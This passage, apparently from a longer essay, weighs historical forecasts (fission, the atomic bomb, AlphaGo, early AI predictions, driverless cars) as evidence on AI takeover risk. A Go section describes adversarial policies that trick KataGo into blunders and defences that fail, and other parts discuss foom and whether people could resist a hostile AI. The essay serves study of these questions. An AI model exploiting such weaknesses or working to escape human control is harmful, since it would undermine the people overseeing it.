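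In January 1939, nobody had measured whether splitting uranium released neutrons, but Szilard had an argument that it must. Heavy nuclei contain more neutrons for each proton than medium-sized ones do, so when uranium splits into barium and krypton, the fragments have about seventeen more neutrons than ordinary barium and krypton atoms. Some of this surplus should come out, although most of the extra neutrons stay in the fragments and turn into protons by radioactive decay. Ten per cent therefore looks too low as the chance that any neutrons came out, but it is easier to defend as the chance that enough came out to sustain a chain reaction.

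Fermi later said that slightly different numbers could have made a chain reaction impossible, and with ordinary uranium it nearly was. By the summer of 1939 he and Szilard had concluded that uranium mixed with water would work, until a visitor, George Placzek, explained that the water absorbed too many neutrons. Szilard then turned to graphite, which slows neutrons down and absorbs few of them if it is very pure. The Germans tried graphite with impurities, gave up on it, and never got a reactor running. Purified uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, avoids much of this difficulty because each fission can cause, on average, far more than one further fission, but someone first had to find a way to separate it.

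*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the story. It goes straight from Szilard's idea in 1933 to Fermi's "Nuts!" as if both were part of one conversation, and calls Hitler Germany's "new chancellor". This leaves out the five years in which Szilard had no evidence and the discovery that changed his position. The website also says that Fermi remained sceptical almost until his own reactor worked. That is hard to reconcile with Szilard's account, in which Fermi kept working on the water design after Szilard had dropped it.

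The website's question about what physical argument lay behind Fermi's "Nuts!" is better founded. Szilard doesn't mention one in his recollections, and the test was not difficult. After Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent some radium, he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon, on 3 March 1939. Fermi soon found them too, in a separate experiment.

Szilard thought that he and Fermi disagreed mostly about what to do. Both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and to Szilard it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Two people could disagree about this even if both put the chance at ten per cent. That disagreement is still the more useful part of the story for the debate about AI, where the probabilities are at least as uncertain and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction also starts at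 ten per cent.

### Doubts after the discovery

Better evidence for Yudkowsky's view of experts dates from after fission became public knowledge. Badash and colleagues found that nuclear physicists in 1939 thought a weapon was so far off that the next generation would have to build it. Wellerstein writes that by 1941 the American committee on uranium had concluded that reactors were probably feasible but that bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort. According to the Nuclear Museum, Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's closest scientific adviser, doubted the "wild notions" of atomic bombs.

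British scientists changed Bush's mind. They had concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty, and an emissary crossed the Atlantic when their report got no response. In late 1942 Bush estimated that the project would cost $400 million and that bomb production would begin around the turn of 1945. The project cost $2 billion, and the first bombs were ready in July 1945. Wellerstein considers the date's accuracy partly a coincidence, because the work did not go as Bush had planned.

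Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite blocks and uranium, under a stand at a Chicago sports ground on 2 December 1942. Each fission in it caused, on average, barely more than one further fission.

### Too cheap to meter

The bomb arrived within seven years of the discovery of fission, but the promises of cheap energy had a different history. In 1939 newspapers again predicted a car that would run more or less forever, and physicists were also keen on peaceful uses, as the American Nuclear Society's *Excitement about U-235 as coal competitor* describes.

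In January 1939 Szilard wrote to the financier Lewis Strauss about fission. In the part of the letter reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, he said that power from fission alone was not "very exciting" because the investment would probably be too high. He had higher hopes for another route, evidently the chain reaction, which might lead to energy on a large scale and perhaps to bombs.

On 16 September 1954, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a dinner of science writers in New York that it was not too much to expect that "our children" would enjoy electricity too cheap to meter. The children of 1954 are now in their seventies and eighties, and they still pay for electricity by the unit. Some of Strauss's defenders say that he was talking about fusion power.

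Strauss's prediction about price failed even though the technology worked. A reactor first produced electric power in 1951, and nuclear plants now supply about a tenth of the world's electricity. Their fuel is cheap, but the plants are expensive to build, so their electricity would not be free even if the fuel were. Szilard had worried about investment costs only for fission without a chain reaction, but they became the main economic problem of ordinary reactors.

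Other promises failed because of weight. The US Air Force began work on a nuclear-powered bomber in 1946, and in the 1950s it flew a working reactor aboard a converted bomber, though conventional engines powered the aircraft. A crew needs heavy shielding from a reactor, which is a serious drawback in an aircraft. When President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, he told Congress that it had taken nearly fifteen years and about a billion dollars, and that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote possibility. Ford's 1958 design for an atomic car, the Nucleon, never got beyond a scale model. Submarines can carry the weight, and the US Navy has run them on reactors since 1955.

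Nuclear energy can correctly appear on lists of both dismissed and overpromised technologies. Doubters were too pessimistic about whether and how soon people could release the energy, while promoters overestimated how cheap and convenient it would be. Whether nuclear energy arrived on time depends on whether the forecast concerned bombs, submarines, aircraft or cheap electricity.

### Would a bomb ignite the air?

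The American web developer Maciej Cegłowski opens his Idle Words talk *Superintelligence* (2016), which argues against the fear of AI takeover, with a calculation from the atomic bomb project. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts. Air is mostly nitrogen, and the first bomb would be hotter than anything in the earth's history, so one test would burn the atmosphere if the reaction could sustain itself.

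This resembles the question about k. The hot region has to gain energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation, and the physicists calculated that it would always lose more than it gained. Cegłowski says they could trust this answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and fairly well understood. He contrasts this with AI, where "intelligence" has no agreed definition and we do not know whether it is a quantity that anyone can maximise.

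His history is slightly oversimplified. He dates the worry to 1945, but Edward Teller had raised it in 1942. In their 1946 report, the physicists found it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation. Bomb physicists also made a serious error in 1954, when the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected about six megatons and got fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that the more common form of lithium would contribute almost nothing.

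Cegłowski is still right that AI has nothing like this calculation. Nobody has an agreed measure, like k for uranium, of whether each improvement in a self-improving AI leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Without one, it is hard to justify either confident predictions of a runaway AI or confident reassurance. The physicists of the 1940s were reassured by the kind of theory that AI lacks. In 1922 the chemist Francis Aston had considered whether releasing atomic energy might detonate all the water on earth. He correctly called the probability too remote to take seriously, but he had no way to calculate it.

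People still circulate the 2016 talk. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) quotes its description of AI risk as string theory for programmers, "completely inaccessible to experiment". That claim was easier to defend before the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test. But the test was about hacking and did not measure how fast an AI can improve itself.

### The warnings of 1946

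The 1946 warning from Einstein's Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Miron counts as a failed alarm, was conditional. The committee wrote that "if war breaks out", atomic bombs would be used and would "surely destroy our civilization". It plainly meant a war between countries with large stocks of bombs. There have been many wars since 1946, but none of that kind, so the prediction remains untested.

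Some of the committee's other statements did come true. It said bombs would become more destructive, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. It also said other nations would discover the secret for themselves, which the Soviet Union did by 1949, partly with the help of spies. Wellerstein thinks the scientists who foresaw an arms race, including Szilard, Bohr and Bush, "truly were visionary" on this point, though he is otherwise quick to criticize Szilard.

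The committee saw no solution except international control of atomic energy and, in the end, the abolition of war. It was wrong about this, at least so far, because the world has achieved neither and civilisation has survived for eighty years. Rhodes gives much of the credit to deterrence. He points out that war killed about 15 million people in 1943, counting the Holocaust, and that the annual toll since the late 1940s has stayed at around one or two million. He adds that deterrence carries the risk of a war that would destroy the human world.

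## Machine Go

Machine Go is the only one of the usual dismissed technologies that is itself a form of AI. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. In 1997 the New York Times had printed a guess that such a win might take a hundred years, and in 2014 a leading Go programmer had guessed ten. People who take AI takeover seriously cite the match as proof that experts can fail to foresee an advance in AI itself. How much it proves depends on how surprising the win was and on whether skill at a board game is any indication of broader abilities.

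### Why the chess methods failed

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The programs that beat people at chess used search. They listed the possible moves, the replies and the replies to those, then scored the resulting positions. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains why this method failed in Go. A chess player has about 40 moves to choose from, and a Go player can have more than 250. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 2.6 million sequences in chess (40⁴) and 3.9 billion in Go (250⁴).

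Scoring was a bigger problem. A chess program can get a rough score by adding up the pieces, with a queen worth more than a pawn, and adjusting for where they stand. Go stones are all alike, and the value of a group depends on whether the opponent will eventually capture it, which may stay unclear for a long time. Results on the 9-by-9 board that beginners use suggest that scoring mattered more than the number of positions, which popular accounts usually stress. That board allows about 10³⁸ positions, far fewer than the 10⁴⁵ of chess. Yet in 2014 programs were only about level with the best professionals on it, long after they had surpassed all human players at chess.

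From about 2005, programmers avoided the scoring problem by using *Monte Carlo tree search*. To judge a move, the program plays out the rest of the game at random, for both sides, thousands of times and counts its wins. If it wins 73% of the random games after move A and 54% of those after move B, A looks better, and the program spends more of its remaining time exploring A. In August 2009, Fuego, a program of this kind, beat the top professional Chou Chun-hsun in an even game on the small board. On the full board, the best programs in 2014 still played like strong amateurs.

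### The forecasts

The "hundred years" line appeared in July 1997, two months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A passage reprinted in *Notch one more for computers* credits it to the newspaper article, but the speaker was Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and keen Go player, who said that it "may be" a hundred years or even longer. Hut pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. That was good evidence of how weak the programs were, but little evidence of how fast they would improve.

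Rémi Coulom wrote Crazy Stone, a Go program that beat Yoshio Ishida, a five-time Japanese champion, in March 2013 after starting with four extra stones. When a reporter for Wired asked him in 2014 how long it would be before a program won without a head start, he said "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat a professional without a head start in 2015.

Schaeffer and his two co-authors, who also built Go programs, wrote in July 2014 that their programs would "eventually" match the best humans, but gave no date. They expected to do this by adding a little Go knowledge to random search. They also wrote that machine learning had produced no truly successful way for a program to learn any game from its rules alone, and that learning by self-play had not proved effective. This fairly described the results up to then, but was a poor basis for predicting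 the next three years.

Several other forecasts were nearly right. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the match with Lee, reports that the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years. By Brundage's count, Yamashita was one year off. Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Brundage published this after AlphaGo's first victory, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast published beforehand. At a gathering about a year before the announcement, specialists in game AI generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

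Brundage made his own forecast by plotting AlphaGo's strength against its hardware and extending the line to the longer thinking time of the coming match. He concluded that the program had a very good chance of winning. Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1.

### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo added two neural networks to Monte Carlo search. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that are adjusted during training. The *policy network* gave each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind first trained it on games from an online Go server to predict the moves of strong human players. DeepMind then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to make the winner's moves more likely. The *value network* estimated who would win from a given position, which supplied the score that Go programs had lacked. It was trained on millions of positions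 from self-play games.

During a game, AlphaGo explored possible continuations one at a time. At each position it followed the move with the highest value of, in simplified form,

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

where Q is the average result of the move so far, P the policy network's probability for it, N the number of times the search has tried it and c a constant. A move with a probability of 40% starts with a bonus of 0.4c, which shrinks to 0.04c after nine tries. The search therefore begins with moves that a strong player might consider and relies increasingly on how they turn out. At the end of each branch, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. When its time ran out, it played the move it had explored most often.

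In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games. Fan won two of five informal games played with less time per move, a detail that Brundage says press accounts often left out. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result in *AlphaGo* on 27 January. One researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) ranked Deep Blue higher in absolute terms because it had beaten the best human chess player, but thought superhuman Go was now quite likely within reach. Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo six weeks after the announcement. In May 2017 a newer version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

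AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind revealed in October 2017, learned without any human games. It used one network in place of the earlier two and began by playing at random. Because a search looks ahead, the move it chooses is usually better than the network's initial choice. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, which improved the next round of searches. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network, trained for forty days, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke.

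### How big the jump was

DeepMind's 2016 paper in Nature described a win over a professional as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". Yudkowsky, writing when the news came out, turned this into the claim that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. But the paper's phrase refers to what people expected, not to the trend. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on the subject, and the trend itself suggests that AlphaGo's lead was smaller.

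Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, with about half of the gain due to faster hardware. A player who is one stone weaker needs a handicap of one extra stone at the start for an even game. Since Crazy Stone needed four against Ishida in 2013, programs on this trend would have caught up with him in about 2017. This is a crude estimate from a single game. Ishida had won his titles in the 1970s, so Lee was probably stronger, and adding three stones for the difference moves the date to 2020. By these estimates, AlphaGo was one to four years early, which fits Brundage's view that it was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule.

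The trend was not perfectly steady, though. Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2014 that progress had slowed, and extrapolating from only the most recent years would have given a later date. Yamashita's *CGOS max rating graph* (2020) plots the best ratings on a server where Go programs play each other. It shows slow gains from 2006 to 2012 and a big jump in 2016, when deep learning arrived. But the server did not run between 2012 and 2015, so the graph cannot show how much of the rise came before AlphaGo.

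One or two researchers at Facebook built a Go program with neural networks, and it gained two or three ranks in a few months. In January 2016, an experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached an even higher rank, reportedly also using neural networks.

Much of AlphaGo's lead also came from its hardware. Players' strength is usually measured in Elo points. If one player has D points more than another, the stronger player's expected share of wins is

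1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 rating points means winning about 76% of games, and a lead of 800 about 99%. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo's rating ranged from around 2,200 on the smallest set-up to well over 3,000 on the largest, which used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Brundage equates this range with the difference between an amateur and a professional. He argues that AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen on the smallest set-up. Earlier programs often ran on far less hardware. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, those at an event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors the following October. AlphaGo's team of fifteen to twenty people was also unusually large for computer Go.

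Hardware cannot explain all of AlphaGo's success. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) notes from DeepMind's figures that exponential growth in hardware produced only roughly linear growth in AlphaGo's Elo rating, so each further gain required more hardware than the last. The methods had also improved. Without any search, AlphaGo's networks played at about the level of the best existing programs, which simulated thousands of games per move. AlphaGo Zero is a harder case for Brundage's explanation because it was much stronger than the version that beat Lee and needed only four of Google's specialised chips to play. Brundage had written beforehand that success through self-play alone ought to raise people's opinion of the methods.

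AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) is the most systematic check for sudden jumps in technology, but it does not settle whether progress in Go was sudden, because Go is not among its completed cases. The investigation examined 38 trends for points where at least ten years of progress at the old rate had arrived at once. Nuclear weapons produced a jump of about seven thousand years in explosive energy per unit of weight. The ratings of the best chess programs contained no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. In a passage that *Discontinuous Progress* quotes, AI Impacts had called Go a particularly important case to check after adjusting for hardware.

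### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008 about "foom", the idea that a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge of each subject and on parts that many companies would develop and share. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. It played better after discarding centuries of human Go knowledge, and one laboratory had pulled ahead of everyone else with a simple design. Within two years, he wrote, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than the best professionals.

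Yudkowsky argued that very fast gains may not need self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero improved its play but did not change the learning method that DeepMind's engineers had written. Retellings sometimes present its progress as evidence that an AI can rapidly redesign itself, which Yudkowsky did not claim. He also admitted that AlphaGo clearly wasn't a general AI and that he would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

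The two-year figure depends on the starting point. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968, puts programs above human beginners by 1987 and takes 2017 as a reasonable date for play better than the best human. Measured from beginner level, the progress took more than thirty years. Programs improved slowly through the amateur ranks, then quickly through the professional ones. If AI's ability to do research follows the same pattern, people would have decades of warning that it was improving, but very little time between an AI that rivals good researchers and one that is much better than all of them.

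Hanson replied that foom depends on whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Programmers have long had simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists. He accepted AlphaGo Zero as an impressive new tool of this kind, but argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, so finding one more is little evidence about whether a few simple ones will ever be enough. Summaries often reduce his argument to "Go is one narrow game".

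Hanson had made a related argument in *How Different AGI Software*, where he compared an earlier Go program to an ordinary product, which a small, secretive team can improve in one leap. He argued that a human-level AI would have abilities as broad as a nation's, and that nations grow steadily because no single invention adds much to the total. He asked believers in foom to collect data on software projects and show that gains in AI come in larger jumps than gains elsewhere.

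The strongest reason to side with Hanson is that Go is easy to practise. The rules are exact, and a computer can tell who won and can play itself using very few resources per game. Yudkowsky responded that humans had the same game and still needed centuries to learn it. But AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games in its first three days, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. The program learned quickly, but it needed an enormous amount of experience. An AI that had to learn from laboratory experiments or negotiations could not learn that quickly unless it could simulate them well or learn from far fewer examples.

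Hanson's position also has a weakness, because he could call almost any single success "one more tool". AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists big, lumpy innovations that make a large difference to a system's performance as something that would change his mind. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that much of the essay also fits the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which combined a simple design with a lot of computing power and beat more specialised programs. Unlike a Go program, they could attempt many kinds of task.

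A later comment, apparently by Yudkowsky, says that reality has proved even more extreme than his side of the debate, because general abilities needed so little complexity. He also draws a less alarming conclusion: if scaling up a simple design is enough, AI might spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence, without a sudden explosion. That supports his view of simple designs more than his idea that a single project would leave everyone behind. Several companies now have comparable models, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

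### How people beat the machines again

Lee's one victory, in the fourth game, had already shown that AlphaGo could go badly wrong. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) described AlphaGo as winning games that human players thought were close. He added a note that the way it lost game four had partly invalidated his post.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022 by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, describes a program trained specifically to defeat KataGo, a freely available successor to AlphaGo that plays better than any human. In the final version of the study, the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help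 during play.

KataGo's developers trained it on the kinds of positions that had fooled it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others. All three helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against the developers' version, 81% against a version trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and 78% against a program with a different kind of network.

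Sceptics can fairly conclude that a program can be "superhuman" in its usual results and still have weaknesses. A superintelligence might also have weaknesses that people could exploit. But the researchers could practise against a copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, and people resisting a hostile AI might not have that chance. They also published their attack more than six years after AlphaGo's win over Lee, and a takeover might not leave that much time.

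The failed defences matter more to people worried about AI than the defeats do, because researchers knew what was wrong with a program that plays a single game with exact rules and still could not reliably fix it. Good average behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a broader system will behave well in unusual situations, especially when someone is trying to make it fail. This is a clearer reason to expect accidents and misuse than to expect takeover, because an AI that people can trick into elementary blunders would have trouble keeping control against determined opponents.

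## AI's own missed deadlines, from 1957 to driverless cars

Computers mastered Go slightly ahead of schedule, but AI researchers and companies have missed many other deadlines, some by decades. This record is the sceptics' favourite evidence, though it also complicates their case because computers can now do much of what early promoters predicted.

### Ten years to a chess champion

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, a social scientist who helped found AI, told a meeting in Pittsburgh what he and his colleague Allen Newell expected computers to do within ten years. They published the talk in 1958, so accounts date the predictions to either year. The best-known prediction is that "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it", as reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

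Simon and Newell were extrapolating from real successes. Their Logic Theorist program had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of a standard work on logic. They could also cite a computer that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications and another that played checkers fairly well.

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, forty years after the talk. The second prediction was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. The earliest good candidate is from 1996, when a program solved an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, though a person had posed it. The other two predictions were that critics would admire a computer's music and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Whether either came true is a matter of opinion.

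*ComputerChess History*, written shortly before Deep Blue's win, attributes the delay to researchers who grossly underestimated the complexity of human thought and the difficulty of modelling it. That explains why Simon and Newell's approach was slow, since they wanted programs to choose moves roughly as people do. Deep Blue did very little of this and instead examined about 200 million positions a second. The forecast was right about feasibility, wrong about timing and mostly wrong about the method.

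Simon went further in a 1965 book, writing that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do. That was false in 1985 and is still false. But he also distinguished what machines could do from what it would be economical to have them do, and he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings or face-to-face work with others. People who quote the first prediction usually leave out the second, which has proved much more accurate.

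### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters a simulation of the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had invented. After fifty trials it could tell left from right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected such a machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Retellings often misattribute these words to Rosenblatt. The newspaper gave no date for that expectation, but it also reported a promise to build, in about a year and for $100,000, a machine that could read and write. By 1960 Rosenblatt's team had a working machine that could learn to recognise letters and simple shapes.

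Each unit in a perceptron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. No choice of weights and threshold can make a single unit switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on and stay off otherwise. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so the threshold t cannot be negative. With one input on, the unit must switch on, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

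In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved limits of this kind for harder problems, such as telling whether a figure is all in one piece. An extra layer of units removes the difficulty with two inputs, but nobody yet had a good way to train several layers. Minsky and Papert guessed that extending the perceptron to more layers would be "sterile".

They guessed wrong. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) recounts that Rosenblatt wrote about "back-propagating error correction" in 1962 without knowing how to do it, and that others worked out the method between about 1970 and 1982. Engineers now use it to train language models, which still consist largely of units like Rosenblatt's. The Navy's machine, an overpromised technology for half a century, was also an early version of the technology behind today's language models.

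### "Three to eight years"

Perhaps the most damaging quotation that sceptics cite comes from Life magazine. In November 1970, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky there as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months later.

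Minsky said that Darrach had misquoted him, and the historians Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier both record the denial. The technology analyst Benedict Evans still repeats the quotation as fact in *Ways to think about AGI*. The business scholars Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith did the same in a 2021 article for Slate, judging by the summary in Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost*.

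Even if the denial is true, other predictions from the time still hurt the field's reputation. Darrach wrote that other researchers found the timetable wishful, but that many of them said they needed only fifteen years. Minsky had also written in a 1967 textbook that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Sceptics would do better to quote the textbook, since nobody disputes that he wrote it.

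### Why the methods stalled

Many programs of the 1960s solved small problems by trying out possible sequences of steps, but the number of sequences multiplies with each added step. A robot with ten possible actions at each step has 10²⁰ plans of twenty steps, and checking them all at a million plans a second would take about three million years. Researchers used rules of thumb to skip unpromising plans, but a rule that worked for one kind of problem was often useless for another. *Allen Newell* (1997), a memoir by Simon, describes how, after the first burst of programs, Newell turned his attention to the inflexibility that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind.

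The British government's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI. In his 1973 report, he concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its promoters had promised, and he blamed this explosion of possibilities. He thought better of specialised automation and of computer models of the brain. He mainly criticised the work on robots and general-purpose programs that was supposed to connect the two. In a televised debate that year, he argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage.

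The council then cut its support, and only a few British universities kept substantial AI groups. American cuts had separate causes, though popular accounts sometimes blame Lighthill for the whole of the first "AI winter", a period when funding and interest decline. In 1969 Congress told the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose. In 1974 the department's research agency, disappointed with the results, cancelled a large speech-recognition project at Carnegie Mellon University.

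Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, which applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that programmers had collected by interviewing specialists. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason by logic, running many steps at once. An early plan included translation between languages at 90% accuracy. Britain and the United States responded with large programmes of their own. Japan's researchers built parallel machines that ran logic programs quickly, but by 1992 they had nothing close to the publicised computer that could converse and translate, and cheap general-purpose machines had overtaken specialised hardware. Expert systems had also disappointed their buyers, because they failed on cases their rules did not cover and every change in a business meant writing more rules.

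The AI winters are hard to interpret as evidence. They show that funders lost patience, and the cuts probably delayed the promised advances further. But more money in 1974 would hardly have produced a language model, because computers were far too slow and there was no internet to supply the text. Researchers at the time could not have known how much computing power they lacked.

### What the critics got wrong

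The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He also reported, correctly, that a ten-year-old had beaten an existing chess program. The story is usually told as if he had declared that no computer could beat a ten-year-old at chess, and then lost to one himself. He did lose to an MIT program called Mac Hack in 1967, but one philosopher's defeat is weak evidence of what computers can or cannot do.

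Dreyfus made a more interesting mistake about method. He argued that good chess players don't find their moves by counting out alternatives, because they first notice which part of the board matters. He thought programs limited to counting would get stuck because the alternatives multiply too fast. He was right about people, but Deep Blue counted out alternatives on an enormous scale and beat the best human player, so his accurate account of how people play was a poor guide to what a machine needed.

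His predictions about language and common sense were much better. He expected programs that followed written rules to stall on both, and they did. Researchers made progress after they stopped writing the rules and let networks learn from examples. That progress fits his criticism of rules but is harder to reconcile with his belief that understanding requires a body and a human way of life.

David Levy, a British chess master, was a more careful sceptic. In 1968 he bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, and lost to a program in 1989. His doubts about the programs of 1968 led him to a correct prediction about the next ten years, but if he had concluded from the same doubts that no program would ever beat him, he would have been wrong.

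### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best recent test of promises about AI, because those promises had dates, came from people with large budgets, and concerned a skill almost any adult can learn.

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | Waymo, Google's former car project, opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
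| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla gave no such demonstration by then |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019 | Its company Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and GM closed the business in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla opened its first taxi service in 2025, with an employee in each car |

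Brooks keeps a chart of twenty such forecasts by executives, eighteen of which were due by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he wrote that none of the eighteen had come true, even late. His count seems to depend on a strict definition of driverless, which excludes cars that get help from remote staff. If we include those cars, Brin's promise came true about three years late.

The executives had seen impressive demonstrations. As early as 1995, a Carnegie Mellon van had steered itself for 98% of a trip across the United States. The remaining 2% is where the difficulty lies, because it consists of many situations that are each rare. Rare failures are also slow to measure. Americans have roughly 1.09 road deaths per hundred million miles. If a fleet of driverless cars had exactly that death rate, r, its chance of covering m miles without a death would be

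e^(−rm)

which falls to 5% when m is about 3/r, or 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND made this calculation in 2016 to show that test driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars in a reasonable time.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how a rare situation can disrupt driverless cars. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks adds that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger has left open.

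Paid driverless service is nevertheless a real business in late 2026. Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It operates in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Using state data, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September, but that nearly half the miles it drives there are without a passenger.

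Tesla's driverless service is smaller than its registrations suggest. By 17 November it had registered 1,507 vehicles for driverless operation in Texas, against Waymo's 1,321, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) cautions that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. The service runs in eight cities in Texas and Florida and still uses a safety supervisor in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). Musk had promised a million robotaxis six years earlier. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go was operating or testing in 30 cities by October, and its cars had driven 390 million kilometres autonomously, according to Yang's *百度Q3财报* (2026), which cites the company's results. That is about 240 million miles, still short of Kalra and Paddock's figure.

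Rare situations still cause driverless cars to fail. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over the same weakness, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the latest failures came after the company had made corrections. Waymo still serves ordinary streets, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that its crash rate per mile is falling.

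### Brooks keeps score

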